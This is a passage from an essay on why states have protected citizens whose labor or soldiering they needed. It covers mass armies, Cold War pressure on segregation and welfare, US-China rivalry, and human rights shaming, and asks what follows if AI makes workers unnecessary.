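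Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that conscription changed how elites treated the population. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), governments had to persuade people to fight and endure war, so they provided public goods and took less for themselves. They also tried to make the population more alike, for instance by teaching everyone a single national language. A government can also motivate soldiers by teaching them to hate the enemy, which costs much less than providing public goods such as hospitals.

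Britain shows how military needs could improve children's health. In 1899, the army in Manchester rejected about 8,000 of 11,000 volunteers for the Boer War as unfit. An official inquiry into the nation's physical condition followed, and Parliament allowed local authorities to provide school meals in 1906 and required medical inspections of schoolchildren in 1907. The children were years away from useful work, but the government expected to need them later.

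Military service also strengthened claims to the vote. Britain's Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to men at 21, or at 19 if they had served in the war, and took it away from most conscientious objectors for five years. Indian soldiers got much less for their service. More than a million Indians served overseas in the First World War. The British government needed these soldiers but did not need the consent of most Indians, and the reforms of 1919 gave the vote only to a small minority, mostly property owners.

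Scheve and Stasavage found that mass armies also led governments to tax the rich. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918, and Britain's rose from about 8 percent to more than 50. Rates rose much less in countries that did not mobilize large armies. Governments would have needed more money for the war in any case, but they could have raised it from everyone. Scheve and Stasavage think they turned to the rich because people argued that if the state conscripted poor men to fight, it was only fair to conscript the wealth of the rich too.

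In a separate study of inheritance taxes in 19 countries, Scheve and Stasavage found strong evidence that mass mobilization raised taxes on the wealthy and little evidence that extending the vote did. This counts against Acemoglu and Robinson's view that the vote led to redistribution. It is also a bad sign for people whose labor is no longer needed, because Scheve and Stasavage expect the fairness argument to lose its force when states fight without mass armies.

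Military rivalry may also have been good for schools. After Prussia defeated France in 1870 and 1871, many French people blamed the defeat on their country's inferior schools, and in the early 1880s France made primary education free and compulsory. Philippe Aghion, Xavier Jaravel, Torsten Persson and Dorothée Rouzet studied European countries over 150 years and a larger group of countries after 1945, and found that governments invested more in primary education when they faced military threats.

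The threat may not have caused all of this investment in education, but the pattern also held when Aghion and his coauthors measured danger by rivalries among a country's neighbors. Democracies invested less in education than other states with similar characteristics, but they increased their investment more when threatened. A dangerous neighbor could therefore help poor children get an education, as long as their government thought that literate people made better soldiers and workers.

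### States rarely die

Selection among states would be weak if failure seldom had serious consequences. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that about a third of the states that had existed since 1816 were gone by 2000. Most had been taken over by force, but very few of these takeovers came after 1945, when conquering a whole country became much less acceptable. States that lay between two rivals, like Poland in 1939, were the most likely to disappear, and a healthy and educated population could do little to offset that location.

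Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, kept its borders through more than three decades of misrule by Mobutu Sese Seko, while its roads fell apart. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argued in 1990 that African states had stayed weak partly because they seldom had to fear invasion. Their rulers could survive without an effective tax system, so they could also neglect many of the services that make people willing and able to pay taxes. Mobutu also had money from copper and foreign aid.

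States can learn from rivals without going to war. *Testing Tilly*, which examines the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that war made the modern state, found that states facing more conflict were more likely to develop strong institutions. Even peaceful states became stronger when their neighbors were prone to conflict. Conflict may also be more common where states already have the means to fight, so the causation could run partly the other way.

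Trade can have a similar effect. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that territorial states beat other forms of government in Europe partly because they could standardize weights and measures. This helped their economies, and richer states could fight better. China's leaders after 1978 copied much from richer capitalist neighbors that had never defeated them in a war. Hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty, though without gaining free elections, at a time when the government needed their work in its new factories.

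Helen Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad found evidence of such pressure over two centuries in *Technological change and the international system*. Countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more states, because leaders feared that a rival could attack or coerce them. Changes in the concentration of power came before changes in adoption, which makes it less likely that new technology caused both.

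A government that delayed automation to preserve its workers' bargaining power would risk falling behind rivals that did not. Rivalry could therefore lead states to adopt AI sooner than they otherwise would, even if doing so weakened their citizens.

### Drones and infantry in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether drones can replace mass armies. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defense institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones caused 60 to 70 percent of the damage to Russian equipment. Ukraine's drone troops made up about 2 percent of its armed forces that year but hit about a third of all targets, according to their commander, Robert Brovdi. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only flying drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers.

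Most of these drones still had human pilots, and Watling and Reynolds found that 60 to 80 percent of the small attack drones flown by video link failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, reported in March 2025 that automatic guidance could raise the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need fewer than one and a half flights per hit instead of almost seven, so the same number of pilots could do five times as much damage.

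Yet both armies were very large. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine had 880,000 soldiers, and Russia was trying to increase its army to 1.5 million. Drones could make open ground deadly, but infantry still had to hold it. Where Ukraine lacked infantry in 2025, Russian soldiers slipped through the gaps in groups of two or three. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties.

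Other European governments also acted as though they would need more soldiers and would not replace them with machines in the next few years. Denmark extended its draft lottery to women in July 2025, and Croatia's parliament voted in October to bring back conscription. In December Germany passed a law to increase its forces from about 180,000 to 260,000 by 2035, mainly by recruiting volunteers.

A need for soldiers did not always bring people rights. Russia paid men to enlist, and in some regions the signing bonus in 2025 was about two years' average pay. It also freed prisoners in return for enlisting. In selectorate theory's terms, these were targeted transfers to the men who signed up, and other Russians got no more say in government.

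Ukrainians could still influence their government even though martial law had postponed elections. When parliament weakened two anti-corruption agencies in July 2025, thousands of people protested, and parliament restored the agencies' independence nine days later. President Zelensky needed a population willing to keep fighting. He also needed money from the European Union, which had objected to the law, so it is hard to say how much the protesters achieved alone.

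In early 2026, war still required large numbers of people. But a growing share of the killing depended on a few skilled pilots and on factories, and better automatic guidance would reduce the need for pilots. A state that could build drones without workers and use them without pilots would need its population mainly to hold ground, until robots could do that too.

### What it would cost to support people a state does not need

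In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to change what makes states powerful. Wealth and population size used to matter most. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a state's power will depend more on how capable its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them. The paper still calls for the United States to attract foreign AI scientists, but a country could recruit them while neglecting almost everyone else.

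Hendrycks and colleagues also treat political stability as part of a state's competitiveness, and want governments to deal with the disruption from rapid automation. A country full of angry people without incomes might be easier for a rival to weaken. This gives its government some reason to support them, unless AI surveillance could keep them under control, which Hendrycks and colleagues also consider possible.

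Whether rivalry would force a government to neglect its citizens depends on the cost of supporting them. Suppose a decent income for everyone would take 30 percent of output today. If AI increased output tenfold, the same income would take only 3 percent, and a state could probably afford that without becoming dangerously weak.

The cost of supporting citizens could add up if their incomes kept pace with the economy. For example, suppose two equally strong states could each grow by 20 percent a year by reinvesting everything they can. If one gave its citizens 3 percent of output every year, it would invest less and grow by 19.4 percent. After about 45 years, its economy would be only 80 percent as large as its rival's. If it kept citizens' incomes at the original level, those incomes would soon be a negligible share of output and the gap would stay small.

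Drago and Laine accept that abundance could soften competition in this way, but they warn in *The Intelligence Curse* that neither rivalry nor greed has a natural limit. Rivals could always find a use for another 3 percent. The arithmetic suggests that a government could be generous and still survive the competition, but that is not a reason for a selfish government to become generous.

Assadi writes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government, strong cooperation among states, or weapons that greatly favor defense could each in principle stop competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody wants. Defensive weapons are probably the most plausible of these for any single country, because a state that is hard to invade can safely be weaker than its neighbors.

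A state that is unlikely to be invaded could spend more on its citizens, or its ruler could keep the money. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and its enemies have strong reasons not to invade. Yet the United Nations estimated that about 45 percent of its people were undernourished between 2020 and 2022.

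## Cold War rivalry, civil rights and the welfare state

From the late 1940s, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to convince the rest of the world that it offered ordinary people a better life than the other did. This kind of competition between regimes could protect even people whom nobody needs as workers or soldiers, because a government that mistreats them makes its rival look better. North Korea's rulers, by contrast, can let people go hungry partly because they seem to care little what foreigners think.

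Historians have credited Cold War rivalry with helping to end legal segregation in the United States and to expand welfare states in Europe. The case for the first claim is stronger.

### American segregation in the foreign press

For *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative*, the legal historian Mary Dudziak (1988) searched State Department files from the 1940s and early 1950s and found American diplomats in many countries reporting foreign criticism of American racism. In 1946 a Fiji newspaper reported a mob killing of four Black people in Georgia. In 1949 an Indian paper ran the headline "Untouchability Banished in India: Worshipped in America." When Mississippi sentenced two 14-year-old Black boys to death for murdering their white employer, the American embassy in London received 302 letters and petitions, but the governor refused to spare the boys.

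Discrimination also offended foreign officials directly. In 1947 a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, told Haiti's agriculture minister that he could not stay or eat with the other guests at a conference. Haiti's ambassador said his government was inclined to refuse future invitations to any state where its delegates might face such treatment.

In August 1946 the Soviet newspaper *Trud* drew on American press reports to describe lynchings, poll taxes and the debts that tied Black farmers to white landowners. By 1949 the American embassy in Moscow considered race one of the main themes of Soviet propaganda about the United States. The diplomats doubted, probably rightly, that the Soviet government wanted to help Black Americans, but the attacks were effective because much of what they described was true. A Dutch official told an American diplomat that criticism of American racial attitudes worked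 extremely well in Europe and even better in Asia.

Black organizations saw an opportunity in the Cold War. In October 1947 the NAACP, the leading US civil rights organization, sent the United Nations a petition against American racism, written mainly by W. E. B. Du Bois. The Soviet Union proposed an investigation, which the UN's human rights commission rejected. But the attorney general, Tom Clark, said the petition had humiliated him, and he announced that he would strengthen the Justice Department's civil rights section.

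Publicity was an easier response than reform. In 1947 an American official in Burma wrote a newspaper article about the more than fifty Black people who held major teaching posts at American universities, without mentioning segregation. The State Department also sponsored Black speakers, such as Max Yergan, who told a Nigerian audience in 1952 that American race relations were improving. A government that needs citizens to vouch for it abroad has some reason to treat them well, and people without jobs could fill this role. But the government chooses whom to send. In 1951 William Patterson presented a petition accusing the United States of genocide against Black Americans, and officials took his passport when he came home.

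### From the Brown brief to Little Rock

In 1946 Dean Acheson, later secretary of state, wrote that the State Department often found it "next to impossible" to answer foreign critics of American discrimination. Southern members of Congress blocked civil rights bills that could have given diplomats a better answer, so President Truman's Justice Department turned to the courts.

In 1948 the Justice Department intervened in *Shelley v. Kraemer*, a case about agreements among white homeowners not to sell to Black buyers, and quoted Acheson's letter. The Supreme Court ruled that courts could not enforce such agreements. The department then argued against segregation in railway dining cars and universities, and won those cases too.

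In December 1952 the Justice Department filed its brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, on segregation in public schools. The brief argued that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made friendly countries doubt that the United States was sincere about democracy. Secretary of State Dean Acheson added that the damage had grown over the past six years, and that foreigners found school segregation especially hard to understand. The Court ruled in May 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Within an hour, Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, was sending the news to Eastern Europe.

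Dudziak does not claim that foreign policy decided how any justice voted. The Court's opinion contains no Cold War argument, and NAACP lawyers had been attacking segregation in court since the 1930s. She considers whether officials simply believed in racial equality and found the Cold War a convenient argument for it, but rejects this because the State Department's files contain so much evidence of real concern about foreign opinion. The files are good evidence of a motive, but they don't show how long segregation would have lasted without that motive.

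The Brown decision had little immediate effect in most of the South. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock. The Soviet youth newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* printed photographs under the headline "Troops Advance Against Children!", according to Hot Air (2017). Rival political parties in Uganda competed to send President Eisenhower the angriest letter, according to UALR Exhibits' *Central High School*.

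Eisenhower had repeatedly refused to endorse the Brown decision in public. On September 24 he sent federal troops to escort the students into school and told Americans that their enemies were "gloating" over Little Rock. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had urged him to act. But Faubus was also defying a federal court, and few presidents could have allowed that even without the Cold War.

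### Interest convergence

The legal scholar Derrick Bell had proposed an explanation for Brown in 1980, before Dudziak did her research. He argued that Black Americans gain rights only when their interests converge with those of white Americans, particularly powerful ones. By 1954 the government wanted a better image abroad and hoped to make radical politics less attractive to Black citizens at home, so ending legal segregation served its interests too. Bell concluded that rights won this way would weaken once white interests changed.

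Justin Driver, another legal scholar, objected in 2011 that the theory is too flexible, because almost any reform benefits some white people in some way and can therefore be counted as convergence. Bell's prediction about withering is easier to check, because it implies that reform will stop once the government has what it wants.

Events after Little Rock mostly fit that prediction. In 1958 the Supreme Court rejected Arkansas's defiance, but the desegregation it upheld in Little Rock was only token. Dudziak (1997), in *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs*, concludes that an image of constitutional equality was enough to satisfy foreign policy needs. Faubus then closed the city's high schools for a year. Figures collected by the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg show that only 1.2 percent of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children in 1963–64,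 a decade after Brown. By 1972–73, after Congress had allowed officials to withhold federal money from segregated districts, 91 percent did.

Concern about foreign opinion could also lead businesses to make exceptions for foreigners. Truman's civil rights committee noted in 1947 that restaurants and hotels in Washington often turned away dark-skinned foreign officials, then served them after learning that they were not American. In 1961, reporters from a Black newspaper in Baltimore dressed up as diplomats from an invented African country. Several restaurants served them despite refusing Black Americans.

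### Who won the Civil Rights Act of 1964?

*Cold War Civil Rights*, Blevins's summary of Dudziak's later book, describes President Kennedy as showing only hesitant interest in civil rights during his first two years. In spring 1963 the police in Birmingham, Alabama, used dogs and fire hoses on protesters, many of them children, and the photographs went around the world. Newly independent African countries were also sending diplomats to the United States, where some restaurants refused to serve them. In June Kennedy proposed a law against segregation in restaurants, hotels and other public places. Secretary of State Dean Rusk testified for it in the Senate, and Congress passed it in 1964 with a ban on discrimination by employers.

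The photographs would not have existed without the protests. Martin Luther King and other organizers had chosen Birmingham partly because they expected its police commissioner, Bull Connor, to react violently. The legal historian Michael Klarman argues that such scenes mattered most because they turned white northerners against segregation. That change in opinion explains the votes in Congress better than foreign opinion does, since senators answered to American voters.

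Black voters in the North had mattered for even longer. In November 1947 Truman's adviser Clark Clifford warned him that they might vote Republican unless he took a strong position on civil rights. Truman asked Congress for laws that had no chance of passing, and during the 1948 campaign he ordered the armed forces to desegregate. Some historians think Black voters in northern cities gave him his narrow victory. Many of these voters or their parents had left the South for factory jobs, so even this influence came partly from demand for their labor.

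The protesters also had economic leverage. Black shoppers in Birmingham boycotted downtown stores, whose owners then pressed for a settlement. People living on a small state benefit instead of wages could still march, but they would have less money to withhold.

Anticommunism also helped opponents of civil rights. Herman Talmadge, the governor of Georgia, claimed that only communists would gain from the Brown decision, and asked, "Who cares what Pravda prints!" Federal officials harassed Black activists on the left, and in 1950 the NAACP resolved to expel any local branch under communist control. The historian Carol Anderson argues that the NAACP had wanted to campaign for economic and social rights, such as health care and housing, but narrowed its campaign to legal equality because its opponents could portray anything more as communist.

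Economic change was harder to get than legal change. In 1966 the labor leader A. Philip Randolph and his allies published a "Freedom Budget" of $185 billion over ten years to provide jobs for everyone who could work and an income for those who could not. Congress never adopted it. The economists John Donohue and James Heckman found that the 1964 Civil Rights Act did raise Black workers' pay in the South by opening better jobs to them, but a ban on discrimination by employers would do little for people if hardly anyone was hiring.

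By then foreign attention was also moving elsewhere. Dudziak's book on the period describes civil rights leaders who saw the Vietnam War draw attention away from their struggle. A government that worries about its image will change what its critics notice, but they may turn to other issues before the mistreatment ends.

### Social policy after the Russian Revolution

American officials worried about what people in India or Nigeria thought of capitalism, and European governments also worried about what their own workers thought of it. The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought Stalin was "good for the common people in the West." He wrote in 1990 that Western welfare states had grown out of fear of the poor, of organized workers and of Soviet communism as a real alternative.

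Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022), in *Reforming to Survive*, looked for evidence of elites' fear of revolution after the Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in 1917. The Bolsheviks had shown workers elsewhere that a revolution could succeed, and in March 1919 they founded the Communist International, or Comintern, to help those workers carry out their own. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites who fear revolution offer the vote because nobody would believe a promise of money. After 1917 many workers already had the vote, so elites had to offer something else.

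Norway is a useful case because it had stayed neutral in the First World War, so its government did not owe benefits to returning soldiers. Radicals took over the Norwegian Labor Party in 1918, and the party joined the Comintern in 1919. Parliament passed an eight-hour working day law that same year. Rasmussen and Knutsen used archives and other sources from these years to trace how elites' sense of the threat changed and what they conceded in response.

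Rasmussen and Knutsen then compared countries. Fear of revolution is hard to measure, so they looked for signs that a revolution was credible. One sign they used was whether a country had representatives at the Comintern's 1919 meeting. They found that countries under greater threat expanded a range of social policies more than others did, and that some of the differences lasted for decades. They think communist parties, which the Comintern helped to create, maintained the pressure.

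A general fall in working hours after 1919, caused by the end of the war and the growth of unions, would have affected countries with and without delegates, so it could not explain why hours fell more in the countries with delegates. The comparison would still mislead if those countries also had stronger unions, which could have won shorter hours without any threat of revolution. The measure is also rough, because most of the delegates were already living in Soviet Russia. Evidence of what Norwegian elites feared at the time therefore adds a good deal to the statistics.

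### Did the two blocs compete over welfare?

Public social spending in 18 rich countries rose from 10.6 to 21.5 percent of GDP between 1960 and 1990. Economic growth, aging populations and left-wing governments could all have contributed. In *Guns and Butter*, Obinger and Schmitt (2011) tested whether rivalry with the communist bloc did too, using data from 16 Western European countries and five communist ones from 1961 to 1989.

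They tested whether social spending in one bloc rose when it rose in the other. They used the average change across the rival bloc to predict each country's change in the same year or the year after. If the estimated effect were 0.3, for example, an extra rise of 1 percent of GDP in the East would go with an extra rise of 0.3 percent of GDP in each Western country.

Other factors could have affected both blocs at once, so Obinger and Schmitt accounted for each country's income, economic growth, employment and share of old people, as well as permanent differences between countries and the periods after the two oil crises of the 1970s. None of the 21 countries fought a major war against another in those years, so wartime mobilization is unlikely to explain the pattern. Union strength is a bigger problem, because strong unions can win benefits even from conservative governments, and the tests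 for Western countries captured only some of labor's influence by including the share of cabinet seats that left-wing parties held.

In most tests that combined the two blocs, spending rose in response to the rival bloc, and the effect was larger after a year. This makes sense because a new benefit takes time to show up in a budget.

The detailed results are less convincing. Obinger and Schmitt had expected countries near the Iron Curtain to respond most, since people there could often watch their neighbors' television, but they found no sign of this. The effect was strong in the 1970s, weaker in the 1980s and absent in the 1960s, even though Western welfare states were growing quickly then. Among Western countries alone, the effect was clear only in the 1970s, not over the whole period. A large communist party at home did not make the effect stronger.

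This last result counts against Hobsbawm's argument. If governments had raised benefits because they feared their own workers, the effect should have been largest in countries like Italy and France, where millions voted communist. Perhaps governments cared more about which system looked better. Or perhaps both blocs expanded benefits in the 1970s for separate reasons, which is hard to rule out with only five countries on one side.

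Historians can show more directly that some politicians had communism in mind. *The Cold War and the Welfare State in Western Europe* (Petersen, Mioni and Obinger 2022) argues that governments used social policy to secure the loyalty of the masses in the first decades after 1945. But their loyalty mattered partly because they worked in mines, railways and factories that a communist-led strike could shut down.

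Communist governments probably felt the pressure more, because they could not win legitimacy through free elections and their citizens knew that people in the West were richer. After unrest in Poland in the early 1970s, Leonid Brezhnev urged Polish leaders to win support by modernizing their social policies. These governments were also short of workers, and better benefits gave people a reason not to leave for the West. A government with enough robots to replace these workers would not have needed to persuade them to stay.

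### Welfare states after 1989

If fear of communism kept Western welfare states generous, they should have become less so after communism collapsed. *Bringing the World Back In*, a working paper on the origins of American social policy after 1945, contrasts this expectation with a more hopeful one, that countries would put what they saved on weapons into welfare.

The end of the Cold War did not quite bring either a shift of military money into social programs or a fall in social spending. American military spending fell from more than 5 percent of GDP in 1989 to about 3 percent a decade later, but much of the saving went to reducing the budget deficit. Average public social spending in the OECD rose from roughly 17 percent of GDP in 1990 to about 21 percent in 2022. Much of this rise reflects aging, since a country with more pensioners spends more even if it doesn't raise their pensions.

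Benefits for people of working age became less generous in many countries after the Cold War. The United States ended its guarantee of cash aid to poor families in 1996, and Germany cut benefits for the long-term unemployed in 2005. However, Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme studied insurance against sickness, accidents and unemployment in 18 rich countries and found that some of the largest cuts came in the 1980s, especially in Britain. The Soviet Union still existed then, though few Western workers still admired it. Germany also created public insurance for long-term care in 1995, when it no longer had a rival system to outdo.

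A welfare program can outlast the fear that led to it, because the people who receive it will vote to keep it, as American retirees do. The years after 1989 are therefore a poor test of whether communism helped to build welfare states. They are a better test of whether welfare states need a rival system to survive, and so far they have not needed one.

Eastern Europe is the most relevant case for people who lose their jobs. As state factories closed, governments let large numbers of workers retire early or claim disability pensions. The political scientist Pieter Vanhuysse found that the number of old-age pensioners grew by 46 percent in Poland and by a fifth in Hungary between 1989 and 1996. He thinks governments did this partly to prevent protest, by separating people who might have organized together. These governments no longer had to compete with capitalism and did not need these workers'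 labor, but still supported them because unemployed workers could protest and vote.

### Conditions the Cold War met

American racism hurt the United States abroad because many governments had not aligned with either superpower. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960 alone, and each had a vote at the United Nations. If every country had already been firmly in one bloc, neither superpower would have gained much from the other's embarrassments.

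The Soviet Union also had a credible offer for people whom capitalism neglected, since it supported anticolonial movements, guaranteed jobs and provided free health care. The offer was weakest for people who did not work. Soviet law treated idleness as an offense, and in 1964 a Leningrad court sentenced the poet Joseph Brodsky to five years of internal exile for "social parasitism." Western governments were therefore competing with the Soviet Union for the support of workers, and had less need to show that they treated other people well.

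Finally, reporters could see what was happening. Much of the Soviet case against the United States came from American newspapers, and photographers stood outside Central High School. The Soviet government hid its own abuses far better, so foreign opinion helped its victims much less. AI could weaken this condition even in open countries, because once convincing fakes are common, a government can dismiss a genuine video as fake.

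### Rivalry between the United States and China

The rivalry between the United States and China in 2025 and early 2026 was mostly about technology and allies. The main aims of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, were faster innovation, more data centers and power plants, and exports of American AI to friendly countries. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China if the U.S. government got a quarter of the revenue. China had tightened export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons, and then suspended some of the controls in a truce.

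China and the United States both courted other countries, mainly with technology. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and promised to help poorer countries develop AI. In December the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on chips, minerals and other AI supplies, and India joined in February 2026. American diplomats in India in the 1940s had worried about headlines on lynching. Their successors had less reason to worry about how Indians saw America's poor, because they were offering India a place in a supply chain.

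The United States and China still argue about how they treat people. American officials condemn China's repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and China's government publishes an annual report on human rights violations in the United States. Ordinary people compare the two systems too. In January 2025, many Americans who expected to lose access to TikTok joined the Chinese app RedNote, where they and Chinese users asked each other about rent, groceries and hospital bills. A year later, Chinese social media users and state outlets were discussing America's "kill line," a video game term they used for the point at which one lost job or medical bill ruins a family.

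This resembles Soviet coverage of American racism, but its main audience was in China. It may even have reduced pressure on the Chinese government to improve benefits, since people who believe that poor Americans are worse off have less reason to demand more. American officials showed no sign of treating the "kill line" as a foreign policy problem, as Acheson had treated segregation. In March 2025 the administration had put almost all of Voice of America's staff on leave, which suggests that it cared less than Truman's had about explaining the country to foreigners.

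Foreign publics may still be open to persuasion. Pew Research Center surveys in 2025 found that opinion of the United States had fallen over the previous year in more than half of the countries covered, while opinion of China had improved in many. A rival state might therefore win some admirers by treating people without work very well.

In 2025 neither China nor the United States offered generous, unconditional support to people without work. Xi Jinping had warned in 2021 against "welfarism" that rewards laziness, and in 2025 the minimum state pension for rural Chinese and others outside the main workers' system was 143 yuan a month, about $20. In July 2025 Congress voted to make many adults work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. If machines took most jobs, either government could embarrass the other by supporting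 people generously without such conditions. Foreigners could check an American claim to be doing so more easily than a Chinese one, since Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th out of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025.

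## International pressure over human rights

People whose government mistreats them can send evidence to organizations abroad that publish it, such as Amnesty International, without waiting for a rival power to take up their case. Activists call this naming and shaming. Like Cold War propaganda, it works only on a government that wants something from foreigners, but here the accusers usually want the abuse to stop.

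### How a complaint travels abroad

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink compared this process to a boomerang. A local group that cannot persuade its own government to stop an abuse sends evidence to allies in other countries. The allies publicize the evidence and lobby their own governments, lenders or investors, who then penalize the abusive government.

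After the 1976 coup in Argentina, the military secretly kidnapped and killed thousands of people. Relatives made lists of the missing and gave them to foreign visitors, and Amnesty International published a report in 1977. The United States cut military aid. In 1978 it also held up credit for a hydroelectric project until the junta agreed to let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights inspect the country. Disappearances were much rarer by the time the inspectors came in 1979, but this was partly because the army had already killed most of the people it was hunting.

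A mother could report her son missing whether or not she had a job, so the first step, reporting an abuse, does not depend on the leverage people have as workers, though the last step, putting pressure on those responsible, sometimes does. A clothing company worries about the people who sew its clothes because customers may boycott it, but it has no such connection with people who make nothing. Even Qatar's labor reforms, which followed years of foreign criticism, protected workers the country needed.

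Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink described what may happen next in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). In their "spiral model," a repressive government first denies the accusations. If the pressure continues, it makes small concessions that it thinks it can reverse, such as freeing a few prisoners. Local groups use these to organize, which makes the concessions harder to reverse. The government then signs treaties and changes its laws, and eventually officials obey those laws out of habit. A government can stall at any of these stages, and many have signed treaties that their police ignore.

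### Tests of naming and shaming

Hafner-Burton, in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), followed 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted how many of three sources (Amnesty, two Western news magazines, and the UN Commission on Human Rights) criticized each country each year. She then looked at abuses the following year, taking account of past abuses, income, population, war and democracy.

For each additional source of criticism, torture rose by 0.047 points on a scale from 0 to 2, and disappearances by 0.029. In an estimate meant to correct for how critics choose their targets, violations of political rights fell by 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 6. These changes are small, and the evidence for the fall is weak.

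A president can call an election or change a law more easily than he can control every police officer and prison guard, which may be why political rights improved and torture did not. Hafner-Burton also suspects that some rulers hold elections to satisfy foreigners and then use violence to win them. Alternatively, critics may speak up at the start of a crackdown that would have got worse anyway.

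James Franklin got a more encouraging result in *Shame on You* (2008). He studied 873 protests and other challenges to seven Latin American governments between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments used less repression after critics condemned their human rights records.

The effect of criticism from human rights organizations may depend on who else joins in. Amanda Murdie and David Davis used Reuters reports on these organizations from 1992 to 2004 to study about 130 states. In *Shaming and blaming*, published by OpenGlobalRights, they explain that the criticism had no effect by itself. It helped when the country had many rights groups of its own, or when other governments, international bodies or individuals abroad added pressure. The outside pressure mattered more, and could work even in countries with no local groups. Human rights organizations can also help bring about outside pressure.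 In *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions*, Murdie and Dursun Peksen found that these organizations' activity made sanctions against repressive governments more likely.

Publicity may even limit mass killing. Krain's *J'Accuse!* (2012) found that criticism from Amnesty, the media and the UN commission reduced the severity of genocides and political mass killings between 1976 and 2008. Michael Broache and Kate Cronin-Furman later found this effect only when the victims were political opponents, according to Peace Science Digest's *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities*. In those cases, one Amnesty report raised the chance from 63 to 66.5 percent that the killing would become less severe. It made no clear difference when the killers chose victims by ethnicity, perhaps because such killers were less willing to compromise.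 A government that neglected people to save money, rather than out of hatred, might be easier to persuade.

Human rights treaties give citizens a promise they can use against their own government. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons found that the UN convention against torture helped most in countries that were partly democratic or becoming so. People in stable democracies needed it less, and people in secure dictatorships could not safely sue or protest. This suggests that such treaties offer less protection to citizens whose government no longer fears them.

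### Criticism from rivals and from friends

The political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that the effect of criticism depends on the relationship between the two governments. Condemning an adversary is easy and often popular, but it tends to backfire, as UChicago News reports. Leaders have more influence over allies but hesitate to use it because they might damage trade or military ties. In 2014 Senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the street outside China's embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China responded by suggesting a "Snowden Street" for the American embassy in Beijing, according to Public Seminar.

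Terman and Erik Voeten tested part of this argument with the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members comment on each other's human rights records. Governments were gentler with their friends but also more likely to accept their friends' recommendations.

Criticism from a rival can still work if it persuades people whose friendship the government wants, as Soviet propaganda about segregation did.

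Snyder (2019) doubts that the evidence justifies relying on shaming. One of his examples is the Trump administration's separation of asylum-seeking parents from their children, which drew intense criticism, with results he considers unimpressive. That judgment seems too harsh, since Trump signed an order to stop routine separations in June 2018, about six weeks after his attorney general announced the policy behind them.

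### Why better monitoring can make a country look worse

Hafner-Burton's scores for torture come from the State Department's annual reports, which became longer and more thorough. Suppose police torture 100 people in one year and monitors learn of 20. The government then lets inspectors in, torture falls to 80 cases, and monitors learn of 40. The number of known cases has doubled although torture has fallen by a fifth.

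Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that this problem had hidden real progress. He built a statistical model that allowed the standards behind the yearly scores to become stricter over time, and used records of mass killings as a more consistent measure because they are harder to miss. The usual scores showed little improvement since the 1970s, but his showed substantial improvement. Countries that had ratified the torture convention also scored better than other countries, not worse as they had under the usual scores.

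David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov objected that mass killings are rare, and that a decline in them does not mean torture declined too. Fariss may therefore have overstated the progress. But if he is even partly right, some of the increase in torture that Hafner-Burton found after shaming may have been an increase in reporting. Her method accounts for worldwide changes from year to year, but not for closer scrutiny of a country that has just been in the news.

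### Violation, violator and remedy

People whose labor is no longer needed may have less to fear from torture than from a slow loss of income, health care and schooling. Most governments have made promises about these too. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, adopted in 1966, recognizes rights to social security, food, housing and health. But it requires each state only to "take steps" toward them, as far as its resources allow.

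Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, explained in a speech on AIDS (Human Rights Watch 2000) why it is harder to put pressure on a government over bad clinics than over torture. Torture is shameful even in countries that practice it, and governments have a duty to stop it immediately. A government with bad clinics can say that it is improving them gradually, or that richer countries should have given more help. The Covenant partly supports both excuses.

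In a 2004 article, excerpted in Open Casebook's *Global Social Rights and Global Social Justice*, Roth concluded that activists need a clear violation, a clear violator and a widely accepted remedy. They usually have these when a government acts arbitrarily or discriminates. A government has little reason to listen to activists over its own citizens if they can only say that it should divide its budget differently. Roth therefore wanted to criticize school fees for keeping poor children out of class, rather than simply demand more money for schools.

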